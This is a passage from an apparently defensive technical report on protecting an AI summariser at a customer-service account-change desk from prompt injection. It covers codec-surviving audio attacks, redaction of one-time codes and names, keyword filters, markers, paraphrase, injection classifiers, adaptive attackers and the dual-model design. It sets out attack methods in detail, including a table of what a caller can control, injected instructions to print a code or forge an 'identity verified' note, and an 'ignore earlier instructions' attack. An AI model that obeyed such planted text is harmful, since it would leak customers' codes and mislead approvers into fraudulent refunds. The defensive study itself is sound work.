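An ordinary phone line carries only frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz. The network also compresses the sound with a codec, a method for storing or sending sound in fewer bits, and mobile networks compress it heavily. Chen and colleagues report no test over a phone line or through the air. They resampled and filtered the sound to detect hostile clips, but did not measure how often the attack still worked afterwards.

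Earlier researchers had treated compression as a defence, because it wiped out the small changes that attacks relied on. Roh and colleagues showed in May 2026 that an attacker can design audio to survive it. A codec discards what it treats as unimportant to the ear, so they made their changes inside the representation that a neural codec uses. While preparing the clip, they also simulated compression by a different codec, Opus, which carries many internet calls. At moderate bitrates (the number of bits per second that the codec may use), the attack made open audio-language models produce the attacker's exact text 85.5% of the time on average. In their comparison, changing the sound wave directly, with the same simulated compression, never succeeded more than 26% of the time.

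Heavy compression reduced the attack's success much more. In one scenario, a caller sent altered audio to a bank's voice agent to try to make it write a PIN or confirm a transfer. At 64 kilobits per second, the attack succeeded 80%, 76% and 40% of the time on the three models. At 16 kilobits, where Opus cuts off sound near 4,000 hertz much as a phone line does, the success rates fell to 10%, 36% and 2%. A version of the attack tested on music and prepared without simulated compression failed every time at 32 kilobits or less.

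That is the closest published test condition to a phone line. Roh and colleagues name G.711, the standard codec of traditional telephony, as one route for the attack, but they tested only Opus, MP3 and AAC. G.711 keeps about the same frequency range as Opus at 16 kilobits per second but uses four times as many bits, so the attack could work better over G.711 than the low figures suggest. Mobile codecs, dropped packets and transfers between phone systems are also untested.

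The signals that survive compression are also louder. In the bank scenario on one model, the changes had about a quarter as much power as the speech. The caller's words remained intelligible, but someone playing the recording would probably notice that the audio sounded wrong. In AudioHijack's speech clips, the changes had about a thousandth of the power of an echoing version of the original. Neither team has shown a signal that is as well hidden as AudioHijack's and survives phone-grade compression.

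Near-ultrasound attacks, such as the one in *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), use a loudspeaker to send speech that people nearby can't hear into the microphone of somebody else's device. A caller to the desk doesn't need this technique, because they already control a microphone and don't have to hide the speech from anyone in the room.

### Defences against altered sound

Chen and colleagues adapted several defences and found most of them weak. A prompt that warned the model about injected audio and gave examples lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most misbehaviours. When they asked the model to check its own answer against the user's request, it caught 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of clean clips. It almost never caught attacks that made it refuse or claim to hear nothing, because neither answer looks malicious in writing. The same would apply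 to a note that reports an empty voicemail.

Two defences tried to detect hostile clips by altering the input and checking whether the model's predictions changed. Hiding some of the sound tokens gave a usable signal, but when the threshold was set to make the miss and false-alarm rates equal, each was 21% to 36%. Distorting the sound, for example by filtering or resampling it, worked little better than guessing.

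The best detector examined the model's attention, since the attack works by drawing attention to the sound. It caught 93% of hostile clips, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When Chen and colleagues changed the attack to draw less attention, the detector caught only 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. A desk that rents its model through an online interface usually can't see the attention weights this detector needs.

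The more practical step for the desk is to give the summariser a transcript instead of the audio. Audio crafted to attack an audio-language model then never reaches such a model, and staff can check doubtful lines against the recording. The transcript still contains anything the caller says in plain words, and any code the real customer read aloud unless the desk removes spoken digits first.

### The list for the phone line, voicemail and recordings

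Voicemail suits an attacker better than a live call, since nobody interrupts and the caller can play a prepared clip. Stored recordings matter because the summariser may process them more than once, and because some desks accept audio files that never passed through a phone line.

| What the attacker sets | Live call | Voicemail | Stored recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | Any sentence, though staff may interrupt or grow suspicious | A rehearsed message in the style of the desk's instructions | Old instructions that enter the model's input again with each new summary |
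| Name and number | The real customer's name, and often a forged caller number | The same, with nobody to ask questions | A false identity that stays attached to the file |
| Speaker label | An imitation of a staff member's voice, if both sides share one track | A spoken label, such as the word "agent" | Any wrong label from the original call |
| Background or altered sound | A second voice, or a signal that has to survive the phone line | The same, prepared in advance and played from a file | Sound of much higher quality, if customers can upload files or send voice notes |
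| Language | Any that the recogniser or model handles, though staff may not follow it | Any, with no member of staff on the line | A passage that later readers of the file may be unable to check |
| Timing and length | The last words before hanging up, or a call just after the desk sends a code | A short message, in which a hidden signal is less diluted | A place beside codes that the real customer read out on earlier calls |
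| Number of attempts | As many as staff will answer | Many, at any hour | One file may count as several attempts |
| Delivery to the desk's software | A fake transcript sent straight to the web address, if the software skips the signature check | A fake voicemail, by the same route | A file that no phone call produced |

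## Removing secrets before the model reads the conversation

The attacker at the account-change desk could get the one-time code only because it was in the summariser's input. The desk can keep such secrets out of the case, or remove them before the model reads the text.

### Leaving the code out of the case

The summariser doesn't need the code. The approver needs to know whether the customer repeated it correctly, and ordinary software can check this by comparing two strings. The desk can generate the code, text it to the phone on record, keep it in a store that the summariser's software can't read, and write only its status into the case, such as "code sent 14:02, not yet repeated". This is the strongest protection for the code because it doesn't depend on detecting anything. This fits what Li and colleagues found when they removed voice agents' direct access to customer records.

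*SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) gives a general rule that if a model's output goes straight to someone untrusted, its input must not contain both unfiltered database text and unfiltered text from a user. An automatic acknowledgement that quotes the note is one such output. A summariser needs the sender's words, so the builders have to cut the database text, which they can do by going through the customer's record field by field. A refund decision needs the order, the amount and the state of the return, but not the customer's date of birth or card number.

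Some secrets arrive inside the conversation. The real customer types the code into the chat window or reads it out on the phone, and the software may file a copy of the text message that carried it. Customers also paste in secrets nobody asked for, such as a code their bank just sent. The desk has to find these secrets in running text before it can remove them.

### Ways of finding a secret in text

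The most reliable search is for a value that the organisation already holds. The desk knows which code it sent, so its software can strip out spaces and hyphens, turn number words into digits, and look for those six digits. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for names. Its software searches for the full name of the person the file is about and each part of that name, ignoring capitals. This kind of search is exact and takes little compute, but it can't find the bank's code, which the desk has never seen.

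Fixed patterns can find values that the organisation doesn't hold. A regular expression, or regex, describes the shape of a string, such as an email address. An order number may have the same shape as a six-digit code, so a careless pattern would delete both. Yashwant and colleagues avoid a similar problem by checking nearby words. Their pattern removes a date only if it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", which leaves the years of someone's employment in place. The desk could remove unknown six-digit numbers only when they appear near a word such as "code" or "PIN".

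Names have no fixed shape, so name recognition uses a small statistical model that labels words as people, places or organisations. Two common free tools are spaCy, a language-processing library, and Presidio, a Microsoft framework that combines name recognition with patterns and other checks. The labels need hand-written corrections. In tests by Yashwant and colleagues, spaCy labelled "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person and sometimes extended a name into the address on the next line. The researchers cut names off at line breaks and wrote a list of words never to treat as names. Every new project would need its own list.

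A second language model can also remove secrets. It receives the text with a rule such as "hide the names of patients" and rewrites the text to follow it. This can catch phrases that no pattern describes, such as "the finance director whose wife works for our competitor". Al Masoud and colleagues also tried a narrower version, in which the model only lists the sensitive phrases and ordinary software replaces them.

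A second model that removes secrets would also read the attacker's message, so an injection could reach it. If the model only lists phrases to remove, the attacker might make it miss a secret or remove a legitimate phrase, but could not add any words. If it rewrites the text, the attacker can influence everything the summariser then reads.

### Placeholders and putting the real values back

Replacing every secret with the same word, such as "REDACTED", makes a conversation hard to follow. Yashwant and colleagues number the replacements instead, so that one person becomes PERSON_1 throughout and another becomes PERSON_2. The summariser can still report that one person sent a parcel and another signed for it. However, the software compares whole strings, so when a CV gave the owner's full name at the top and only the first name further down, it assigned the owner two different labels.

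Software can restore the real values after the model has finished. In *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026), it keeps a table of placeholders and values in memory for one request, swaps the values back into the model's reply by exact match, and discards the table. If the program crashes, the reply stays redacted. The researchers prefer this to saving the table on disk, which would create a worse leak than the one redaction is meant to prevent.

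Restoring the original values is risky when the model's input contains hostile text. Suppose the desk replaces the code with CODE_1 and restores all placeholders in the finished note. The attacker's message can ask the model to put CODE_1 in the opening line. The software then replaces it with the real digits, which go out in the acknowledgement. The desk should therefore never make a code restorable. It can restore names, but only in the copy that goes to the approver.

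An attacker can also type a placeholder into a message and have the software replace it with a real customer's name. Agyemang and colleagues put their placeholders in rare angle brackets so that ordinary text won't match them, but someone who knows the scheme can type rare characters too. A WhatsApp contact name broke out of OpenClaw's markers in this way. The software has to strip those characters from incoming messages before adding its own placeholders.

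### What redaction caught in 2026, and what it cost

Yashwant and colleagues tested four designs for removing personal data on 100 invented CVs, which contained 900 personal values to remove and 600 business terms to keep. All four searched for the CV owner's name. One added only patterns and caught 88.9% of the personal values. The other three added Presidio in full, Presidio for names and patterns for the rest, or spaCy's name recogniser with patterns, and each caught all 900. Every design kept all the business terms.

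Both percentages depend heavily on the template. Each CV held nine scored values, one of them a referee's name that no pattern could match, so the patterns-only design was bound to score eight out of nine. The perfect scores came from short, uniform documents that used only five referee names, and the researchers expect every design to miss some values in real text. The timings are more informative. The quickest design with name recognition took about 13 milliseconds per document, compared with roughly nine seconds for the language model's reply, so speed is no reason to leave out name recognition.

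For a harder test, Agyemang and colleagues wrote 1,300 synthetic prompts containing 4,014 marked values. They counted a value as leaked if it appeared word for word in the text that left the user's machine. With patterns and Presidio together, no email address, phone number or US social security number leaked in 500 prompts of ordinary prose, but 6.0% of street addresses, 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organisations' names did. In 300 configuration files and code snippets full of passwords and access keys, 16.2% of the marked values leaked.

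Employee numbers follow a format specific to the employer, and 79.8% of them leaked until the researchers wrote a pattern for that format, after which none did. This result is the most useful one for the desk because a retailer's voucher codes and account numbers also have formats that a ready-made tool won't recognise.

The best practical combination in that study leaked no marked value word for word in the 500 prose prompts. A small model on the user's own machine answered 94% of those prompts, so most of the text never left the machine. That protects users from a supplier that keeps logs, which is the threat Agyemang and colleagues had in mind. It would not protect the desk from injection, because an injected instruction can steer a local model as it can a supplier's model.

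Facts are harder to remove than values. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) breaks 514 real texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, into 8,053 statements that a reader could infer. It marks which statements break rules such as keeping a business plan confidential. After redaction, another model judges which statements a reader could still infer.

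Deleting words and phrases removed 36% to 52% of the sensitive statements, depending on the model, and kept 73% to 85% of the harmless ones. Rewriting the text removed a larger share of the sensitive statements. GPT-5-mini removed the most, 80.9%, by rewriting each text twice, but this kept only 37.6% of the harmless statements. A summary made from that text would give the approver very little information.

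Rewriting can also introduce errors. When Jeon and colleagues checked texts rewritten by GPT-4.1, 150 of 4,460 statements (3.4%) had no basis in the original. The approver could not tell such a statement from something the customer had said.

Some facts remain after any rewriting that keeps the meaning. Agyemang and colleagues tested 20 prompts that identified someone only by circumstances. A judging model could identify the person in 95% of them both before and after redaction, and in 100% after redaction and rewriting. Twenty prompts and a small judge are weak evidence, but their explanation is convincing, namely that the relationships that identify the person are often what the message is about.

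Redaction also made the model's answers worse. In the same study, a judging model preferred the answer to the unredacted prompt 75% to 80% of the time, in samples of 20 to 50. Agyemang and colleagues call the loss modest, but they measured only how often the judge preferred one answer to the other, not how much worse the redacted answer was.

None of these three studies included an attacker trying to inject instructions. Agyemang and colleagues rate redaction as no defence against someone who disguises a sensitive value to get it past the detector. This matters less at the desk, where its software or the real customer writes the secret, and neither deliberately disguises it.

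### Redaction against an attacker

Al Masoud and colleagues did test their system against an attacker, who is the person asking the questions. The system answers from a private collection of documents. Search software finds the relevant passages, and a separate model redacts them without receiving the question. An answering model then receives the redacted passages and the question. For comparison, they also tested an ordinary design that puts the privacy rules, the full passages and the question in one prompt.

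They ran both on synthetic articles with two small open models (7 and 8 billion parameters). The attack was a single manually written instruction to ignore earlier instructions and print everything in the input. The privacy score is the share of applicable rules that the answer followed, judged by whether it contained telltale words such as a doctor's name. The completeness score measures how many of the harmless facts the answer included.

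| Design | Privacy, ordinary question | Privacy, under attack | Completeness, ordinary question | Completeness, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and full text in one prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Rewriting before answering | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Replacing listed phrases before answering | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The single prompt broke half the rules even without an attack, so withholding a secret from a model is much safer than telling the model to keep it. The design that replaced listed phrases did only slightly worse under attack, probably because the redactor had missed some phrases and the answering model then recited them with everything else. More than a fifth of the rules still failed, which would be far too many if the values were login codes. The extra protection needed at least one more call to a model, and the design with the best privacy was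 also the slowest.

This result assumes that the documents are trustworthy, and Al Masoud and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile document could switch off the redaction. The desk can't make that assumption, because the text it needs to redact includes the stranger's message. Searches for known values and fixed patterns are safer there because they can't follow instructions. The desk could still use a model to redact its own records, in a separate request that contains no outsider's words.

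### How Android hides one-time codes

An Android app can ask the user for permission to read all notifications, and malicious apps have used that permission to collect login codes. According to Google (2024), Android 15 and later automatically hide one-time passwords when an app reads notifications, except for a few types of app, such as companions for wearable devices.

Android Authority's *Here's how Android 15 protects your two-factor authentication codes from malicious apps* reports that a system component called Android System Intelligence examines each notification before any other app can read it. If it detects a code, untrusted apps receive only the words "sensitive notification content hidden". Trusted apps are those with a special permission, which Android grants only to apps signed with the system's certificate and to apps in certain roles. The third-party apps that qualify are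 companion apps for watches and smart glasses, and the user's chosen home screen. Android Authority later reported that companion apps for computers also qualify.

The protection is on by default, as the Android source code published by the e Foundation confirms, but turning off "Enhanced notifications" stops the system looking for codes at all. The protection also broke tools that copy codes automatically and stopped Microsoft's Phone Link from showing them on a computer. None of these accounts gives a figure for how often the detector misses a code.

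Whether an assistant is exempt depends on how it reads the message. Some texts stored on the phone carry a short identifier of the app they are meant for, and most other apps can't read them until three hours after they arrive. Android Developers' *Sms* lists eight exemptions for apps with permission to read texts, including the default messaging app, the default assistant, the default dialler and companion apps for connected devices.

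Android 17 extends the delay to texts that name the website a code is for, according to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*. For most apps built for that version, the delay also covers ordinary texts with codes, according to Android Developers' *Verhaltensänderungen*. Digital assistants are among the apps that remain exempt, according to Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17*.

The rules for notifications are less clear. The assistant role's entry in the Android Open Source Project's *Android roles* covers only what the app must be able to do and does not mention hidden notifications. Android Authority's list of trusted apps includes no third-party assistants. But an assistant signed by the phone's maker could qualify as trusted through its signature, so users can't assume that their assistant sees only the masked version of a notification.

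Google built these protections against malicious apps, but an injection works through an app the phone already trusts. The default assistant may be using a language model to read messages, and its exemption for stored texts lets it see the code immediately. Android therefore doesn't rule out the attack on the desk's customers in which their assistant reads the desk's code together with the attacker's message.

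Android 16 also hides codes on the lock screen. According to Android Authority's *Android 16 automatically hides some sensitive notifications from the lock screen*, Google confirmed in May 2025 that Android does this only in riskier situations, such as when the phone is off Wi-Fi and nobody has unlocked it recently. This keeps a thief holding the phone from reading the codes, but it doesn't change what a summariser reads.

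### Digits spoken aloud

A six-digit code typed into a chat window is six digits in a row. A customer who reads it out may say "four eight two", wait for the member of staff to say "yes, go on", and then say "nine one three". A pattern that matches six digits in a row would miss this. The speech recogniser might also write "for" instead of "four", or "five" instead of "nine".

The four studies all tested written text, so they give no error rate for transcripts. The closest evidence is a side experiment by Jeon and colleagues, who gave GPT-4.1-nano each text one short piece at a time. It removed 55.2% of the sensitive statements, compared with 64.1% when it had the whole text, because some statements could only be recognised as sensitive from a later passage. A desk that writes its notes after the call can redact the complete transcript at once, but a summariser that follows a live call would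 have to hold back each turn until the next has arrived.

The desk also knows which digits to look for. Its software can turn number words into digits, join the caller's turns together, and search the result for the code, allowing one wrong digit in case of mishearing. This will occasionally remove digits that aren't the code. If a caller speaks 200 digits, a run of six can begin in 195 places. Of the million possible six-digit strings, 55 match the code or differ from it in one place. These are the code itself and the 54 strings made by putting any of nine wrong digits in any of six positions. If the digits were random, there would be an average of 195 × 55 / 1,000,000 false matches per call, or about one in every hundred such calls. Allowing two wrong digits would produce a false match in more than one in five calls.

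It is better still if the customer never speaks the digits. Call centres that take card payments have long had this problem, because the card industry's security rules forbid them to keep the three-digit security code after a payment goes through. Some pause the recording while the caller reads out the card details. Others ask the caller to key in the numbers on the phone, and mask the tones so that neither staff nor the recording can pick them up. With a pause, staff or software must stop and restart the recording at the right moment, and a caller may say the number too early. Keying in the numbers avoids this, and the desk could collect its six-digit code the same way.

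If a customer does speak the code, redacting the transcript leaves the digits in the recording. Anyone who later transcribes the file without redacting it exposes them to a model again. The desk can prevent this by using the speech recogniser's word timestamps to mute the digits in the recording. If the summariser takes in audio directly, the digits need to be muted before it first processes the recording, so the desk would still have to run a speech recogniser.

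### The attack on the desk without the code

With these changes in place, the attacker again asks to change the phone number on the account. The software texts six digits to the real customer and writes "code sent, not yet repeated" in the case. The attacker's next message tells the model to put the digits in the opening line of the note. Even if the model obeys, it can only invent six digits, which have a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The attacker therefore learns nothing about the code from the acknowledgement that goes out.

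This holds only while the redaction runs. Yashwant and colleagues recommend falling back on pattern matching if the name recogniser fails to load, since a service that skips redaction leaks everything. For the code, the desk should go further and write no note if the search for known values fails. An approver can read the original messages for an hour.

The note can still give away other things if part of it reaches the attacker:

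- Names and addresses. The software can find the customer's own name from the record. A neighbour who took in the parcel appears in no record, and name recognition will sometimes miss one.
- Balances and amounts. The approver has to see the 480 pounds, so the software can't delete every sum of money. The builders can leave out the customer's store credit, but not a balance that the customer mentions in the chat.
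- Facts that a reader can infer. A customer who asks for delivery after a hospital stay has revealed that the house is empty, without using a word that any pattern would catch.
- The state of the identity check. "Not yet repeated" tells the attacker that a live code is waiting on the customer's phone, which is a good moment to ring the customer and pose as the desk.

Removing the code also does not stop the refund attack, which does not need the code. The model's input still contains the passage claiming that the identity check has succeeded, along with the software's own entry that nobody has repeated the code.

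## Filtering out suspected instructions

The desk can't delete a message that carries the refund attack, because the summariser has to report what the sender wants. Several measures therefore leave the message in the input and are meant to stop the model from following the instructions in it. Some change the message or the text around it, and others use a second program to check whether it contains an instruction.

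### Hidden text and suspicious phrases

The simplest measure is to show the model only what a person would see. Before building the model's input, software removes white-on-white text, web page comments and invisible characters, and cuts off the end of any overlong name. Staff who open the original can then find everything the model read.

Most attackers don't hide their instructions, though. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections that a browser agent had met on live websites and added some older test cases. Of 38,675 attacked pages, 33,151 had the injection in an ordinary paragraph, a user's post, a shared document or a message body, and only 586 used hidden text. The true share of hidden text is probably higher, because the researchers moved or dropped any injection that did not also show up in a screenshot.

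A reviewer may also see an instruction but be unable to understand it. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) has a category for instructions that must be translated or decoded first. In 24.4% of the *BrowseSafe++* pages, the injection and the page had no language in common.

Keyword removal deletes phrases on a list, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, but an attacker can word the order differently. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks that openly told the agent to break its rules and attacks embedded in harmless-looking content both succeeded 3.4% of the time, so attackers seem to lose little by dropping the telltale phrases. Deletion also damages honest messages. A customer who writes "ignore my last message, the parcel turned up" is withdrawing a refund request, but if the filter deletes the first four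 words, the request still stands.

### Markers, reminders and paraphrase

Markers are labels that software puts before and after the untrusted text, with an instruction telling the model to treat everything between them as data. They leave the text unchanged. An attacker may be able to type the closing marker, as in the OpenClaw attack, or the model may give the markers little weight. Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs even the role tags that models learn in training, and a developer's own marker is unlikely to do better.

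The desk can state the task both before and after the message, so that the model reads the desk's instruction last. This helps against a message that tries to change the subject. It does less against one that gives a false rule for doing the task, such as a rule that notes on this kind of order must open with the result of the identity check.

In paraphrasing, a model rewrites the message in neutral language before the summariser reads it. This should help when an attack depends on style, as the forged reasoning in the role-confusion study did. But the rewriting model is exposed to injection too, just as a redacting model is. A paraphrase also keeps the sender's claims. "The identity check has succeeded" is already neutral, and a careless rewrite could omit that it came from the sender.

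### How these measures did in INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested markers, reminders and paraphrase on agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The agents had 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and organising files. The researchers planted 56 attacks in file names, file contents, configuration files, program output and archives. The attacks were meant to steal or alter data, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or install malicious software.

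Without defences, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models, according to a model acting as judge. Automatic checks for evidence such as an altered file gave a rate of 15.4%. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time. It often treated the planted instruction as a necessary step in the task and followed it while also doing what the user asked. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a completed task did not mean that the attack had failed.

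The team then compared defences on five models, using 20 of the attacks and up to ten tasks where agents had been most vulnerable.

| Defence | What it does to the input | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 58.2% |
| Reminder | Puts the task in brackets, tells the model to follow only that, and repeats the rule after everything it reads | 14.3% |
| Markers | Labels each piece of outside text by type and adds a warning | 25.7% |
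| Paraphrase | Rewrites outside text as neutral information | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | Replaces text that the classifier flags | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | Replaces text that the classifier flags | 44.0% |

The reminder adds little overhead and worked best, though its effect on ordinary work varied. The share of tasks completed fell by 16.9 percentage points on Gemma-3-12B and rose by 42.4 points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Paraphrasing made attacks slightly more successful on two of the five models. The rewriting model was instructed to keep code and file paths unchanged, which may have preserved the commands in some attacks. Qwen Guard and Llama Guard are classifiers for harmful chat, so their poor results are weak evidence about classifiers trained to find injections.

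These figures apply only loosely to the desk. None of the 20 attacks in the comparison tried to steal data, and nobody rewrote an attack after it failed. The judge also missed 24 of the 60 runs in which human readers saw a successful attack. That sample was weighted towards disputed cases, but the true success rates may still be higher than reported.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that testing a defence with fixed attacks measures how well it copes with old attacks. They tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

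The team mainly attacked prompt-injection defences with an automated search. One model wrote several candidate injections, and software ran each against the defended system. A second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the first model used the promising attempts and their scores to write the next batch. The team also ran a competition for more than 500 people, with 20,000 dollars in prizes.

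They tested markers and the repeated task on AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent handles email, calendars and chat. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The competitors found 265 successful attacks on markers and 178 on the repeated task. One successful attack on the repeated task was disguised as an access policy, with steps the agent had to complete before helping the user.

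Classifiers did little better. The search succeeded 71% of the time against one called PIGuard and more than 90% against three others, including Google's Model Armor. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary company notes, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of harmless text. Using several classifiers together did not solve the problem. However, the search received the classifier's score after every attempt, which a stranger texting the desk would not see.

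A summariser without tools is no safer from this kind of attack. One defence in the study, Data Sentinel, checks incoming text by asking a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the software flags an injection. The attackers got past it with text that redefined the task, so a model told to judge the mood of a message classified it as spam or normal instead.

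Newer models resist adaptive attackers better, but unevenly. Chen and colleagues let a program rewrite injections found on real websites up to 64 times, using the agent's response to each failed attempt. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. The rewritten ones succeeded on 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5, and 78.8% to 95.4% against five other models. The test used agents reading web pages and did not include the strongest models now on sale.

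The results also depended on the attacker's goal. Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or an account, succeeded 7.9% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 28.5% against GPT-5.5. Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded 40.6% and 81.4% of the time. The refund attack only needs to produce a false note at the desk, so it falls into the second category, where both models did worse.

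### Classifiers that look for injections

A classifier scores how likely each message is to contain an injection. The desk sets a threshold and blocks or holds any message that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages.

Product makers rely on such classifiers, as Google did against the notification attack on Gemini. A classifier can be added without changing the summariser, and a small one is cheap to run. Chen and colleagues' classifier cost about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, while large general-purpose models doing the same job cost between 19 and 181 dollars.

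The large models were also less accurate. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%, but missed roughly a fifth of the attacks.

The same study gives a good reason to make detection a separate step. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that injection when asked only to detect injections. A desk could therefore catch some injections even with its existing model, by asking it to check for them in a separate request before it writes the note.

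Choosing a classifier by its published scores is risky. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen classifiers on data read by simulated agents, including one handling customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless items. PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in a collection of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Some of its training data had come from the other half of that collection. The best classifier, Horizon-Labs, had trained on text resembling what agents read. It caught 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo and all the injections in the customer-service data.

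At default settings, the fifteen detectors flagged between 0% and 93% of the harmless items. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to the system message "Password updated." A detector's false-alarm rate on one simulated agent's data largely predicted its rate on the other's, but its rate on ordinary prose did not. The desk should therefore measure false alarms on its own past messages, which it has in large numbers. Liu also used only fixed attacks, so the detection rates are upper bounds.

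A classifier mostly delays an attacker who adapts. Chen and colleagues placed their classifier in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, where it blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages, and then let the attacker rewrite the pages.

| | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks successful within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attacks successful within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
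| Average number of attempts | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The extra attempts matter more at the desk than on a website, because each one leaves a text message in the case, and staff may notice seventeen odd texts about one refund. The attacker will learn less if the desk never tells senders that the filter has stopped a message. Still, the classifier flagged 6.9% of harmless pages, and false alarms affect honest customers every day, even when nobody is attacking. In another study, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), only a check on the model's output kept working against an attacker who adapted over hundreds of rounds.

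### Short texts and transcripts

The classifiers above process web pages, emails and database records. A text message gives them much less context. On a news page, a sentence addressed to whoever is processing the page stands out from the text around it, but a fifteen-word text message has no surrounding text, and nearly every text to the desk is addressed to whoever is processing it.

Honest customers also give orders, such as "cancel it", "send the money back" and "tell your manager". A classifier trained to find commands in documents will tend to flag these. One trained on the desk's own messages could learn that they are normal, but it could then catch an attacker's orders only if they differed from a customer's in some other way.

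*One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) compared 14 jailbreak detectors. Most did well in English and much worse in languages with little training data, although general-purpose GPT and Claude models performed consistently across languages. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tested a detector that compares messages in several languages with a fixed set of English attacks. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught 78% to 92% of attacks that followed familiar templates, but fewer than 10% of more varied ones. Injection classifiers may well have the same weaknesses, and slang and text-message spelling probably make them worse.

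Speech recognition doesn't filter out instructions, because it transcribes a spoken command as faithfully as anything else a caller says (*VoiceSHIELD-Small*, 2026). Its occasional errors may even help the attacker. A misheard word can prevent a match with a keyword list, while the summariser can still infer the meaning from context.

### An honest text and a hostile one

Suppose the desk receives two texts. An honest customer writes, "Ignore my last text, wrong order number. It's the kettle. Just approve the refund please, I already gave your colleague the code." An attacker asks for a refund of 480 pounds and adds, in the style of a shop's terms and conditions, that staff have verified the account and that notes on such orders record this.

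Showing the model only visible text changes neither message. Keyword removal deletes "Ignore my last text" from the honest message, so the note may give the wrong order number, and it finds nothing to delete in the hostile one. Markers and a repeated task leave both messages intact. If they work, the note attributes each claim of a completed check to its sender. Paraphrasing makes the honest message clearer, but it may turn the hostile claim into a plain statement that staff have verified the account.

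Suppose the classifier then gives the honest text a score of 0.7 because it contains two blunt orders, and the hostile text 0.4 because it contains no obvious order.

| Threshold | Honest text (0.7) | Hostile text (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Flagged | Flagged |
| 0.5 | Flagged | Passes |
| 0.8 | Passes | Passes |

Any threshold that blocks the hostile text also blocks harmless text. The scores are invented, but their order is plausible, given PIGuard's result on "Password updated" and the company notes that got past the classifiers in 2025.

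The choice of threshold therefore depends on what happens to a flagged message. If the software rejects it, an honest customer gets no refund and no explanation. If a member of staff reads the original message instead of a summary, the customer only has to wait. The desk can then use the lowest threshold in the table, provided staff have time to read everything it flags. If 2,000 texts arrive in a day and two of them are hostile, a false-alarm rate of 6.9% sends 138 honest messages to staff. At two minutes each, they take more than four and a half hours to read, and staff find at most two attacks. A false-alarm rate of 1% would send them 20 honest messages, which take 40 minutes, but more attacks would reach the summariser.

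## Passing on structured fields instead of free text

If a hostile message gets past the filter and takes over the summariser, the attacker can put any sentence in the note. Builders can assume this will sometimes happen and limit what the model that reads the messages can pass on.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between two models. The acting model takes the user's orders and can use tools. The quarantined reader handles untrusted content and has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between the two. When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes like this:

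1. The acting model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under a label such as VAR1, and tells the acting model only the label.
2. The acting model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the text of the email into the reader's input.
3. The reader writes a summary, which the controller stores as VAR2.
4. The acting model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the words.

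The acting model can pass the two labels along, but it never reads what they stand for. An instruction in the email can therefore spoil the summary but can't make the acting model delete the mailbox. Willison allows one exception, when the reader only sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list before showing it to the acting model.

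This design alone would not help the account-change desk much, because the approver still reads the summary. Willison warned that the summary of a hostile email could persuade a user to paste private data into a website. Similarly, a quarantined reader that writes free text would keep commands away from the payment software but could still give the approver a note reading "identity confirmed, refund due".

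Even a value that is passed along unread can do harm when it is used. If the acting model asks the reader to find a colleague's address in an email and then sends a document there, a hostile email can make the reader return the attacker's address. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent designs, states that an injection can't add an action to the plan but can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. In one of its examples, an agent with access to private notes answers an email. The hijacked reader copies the notes into the reply, and the agent sends it.

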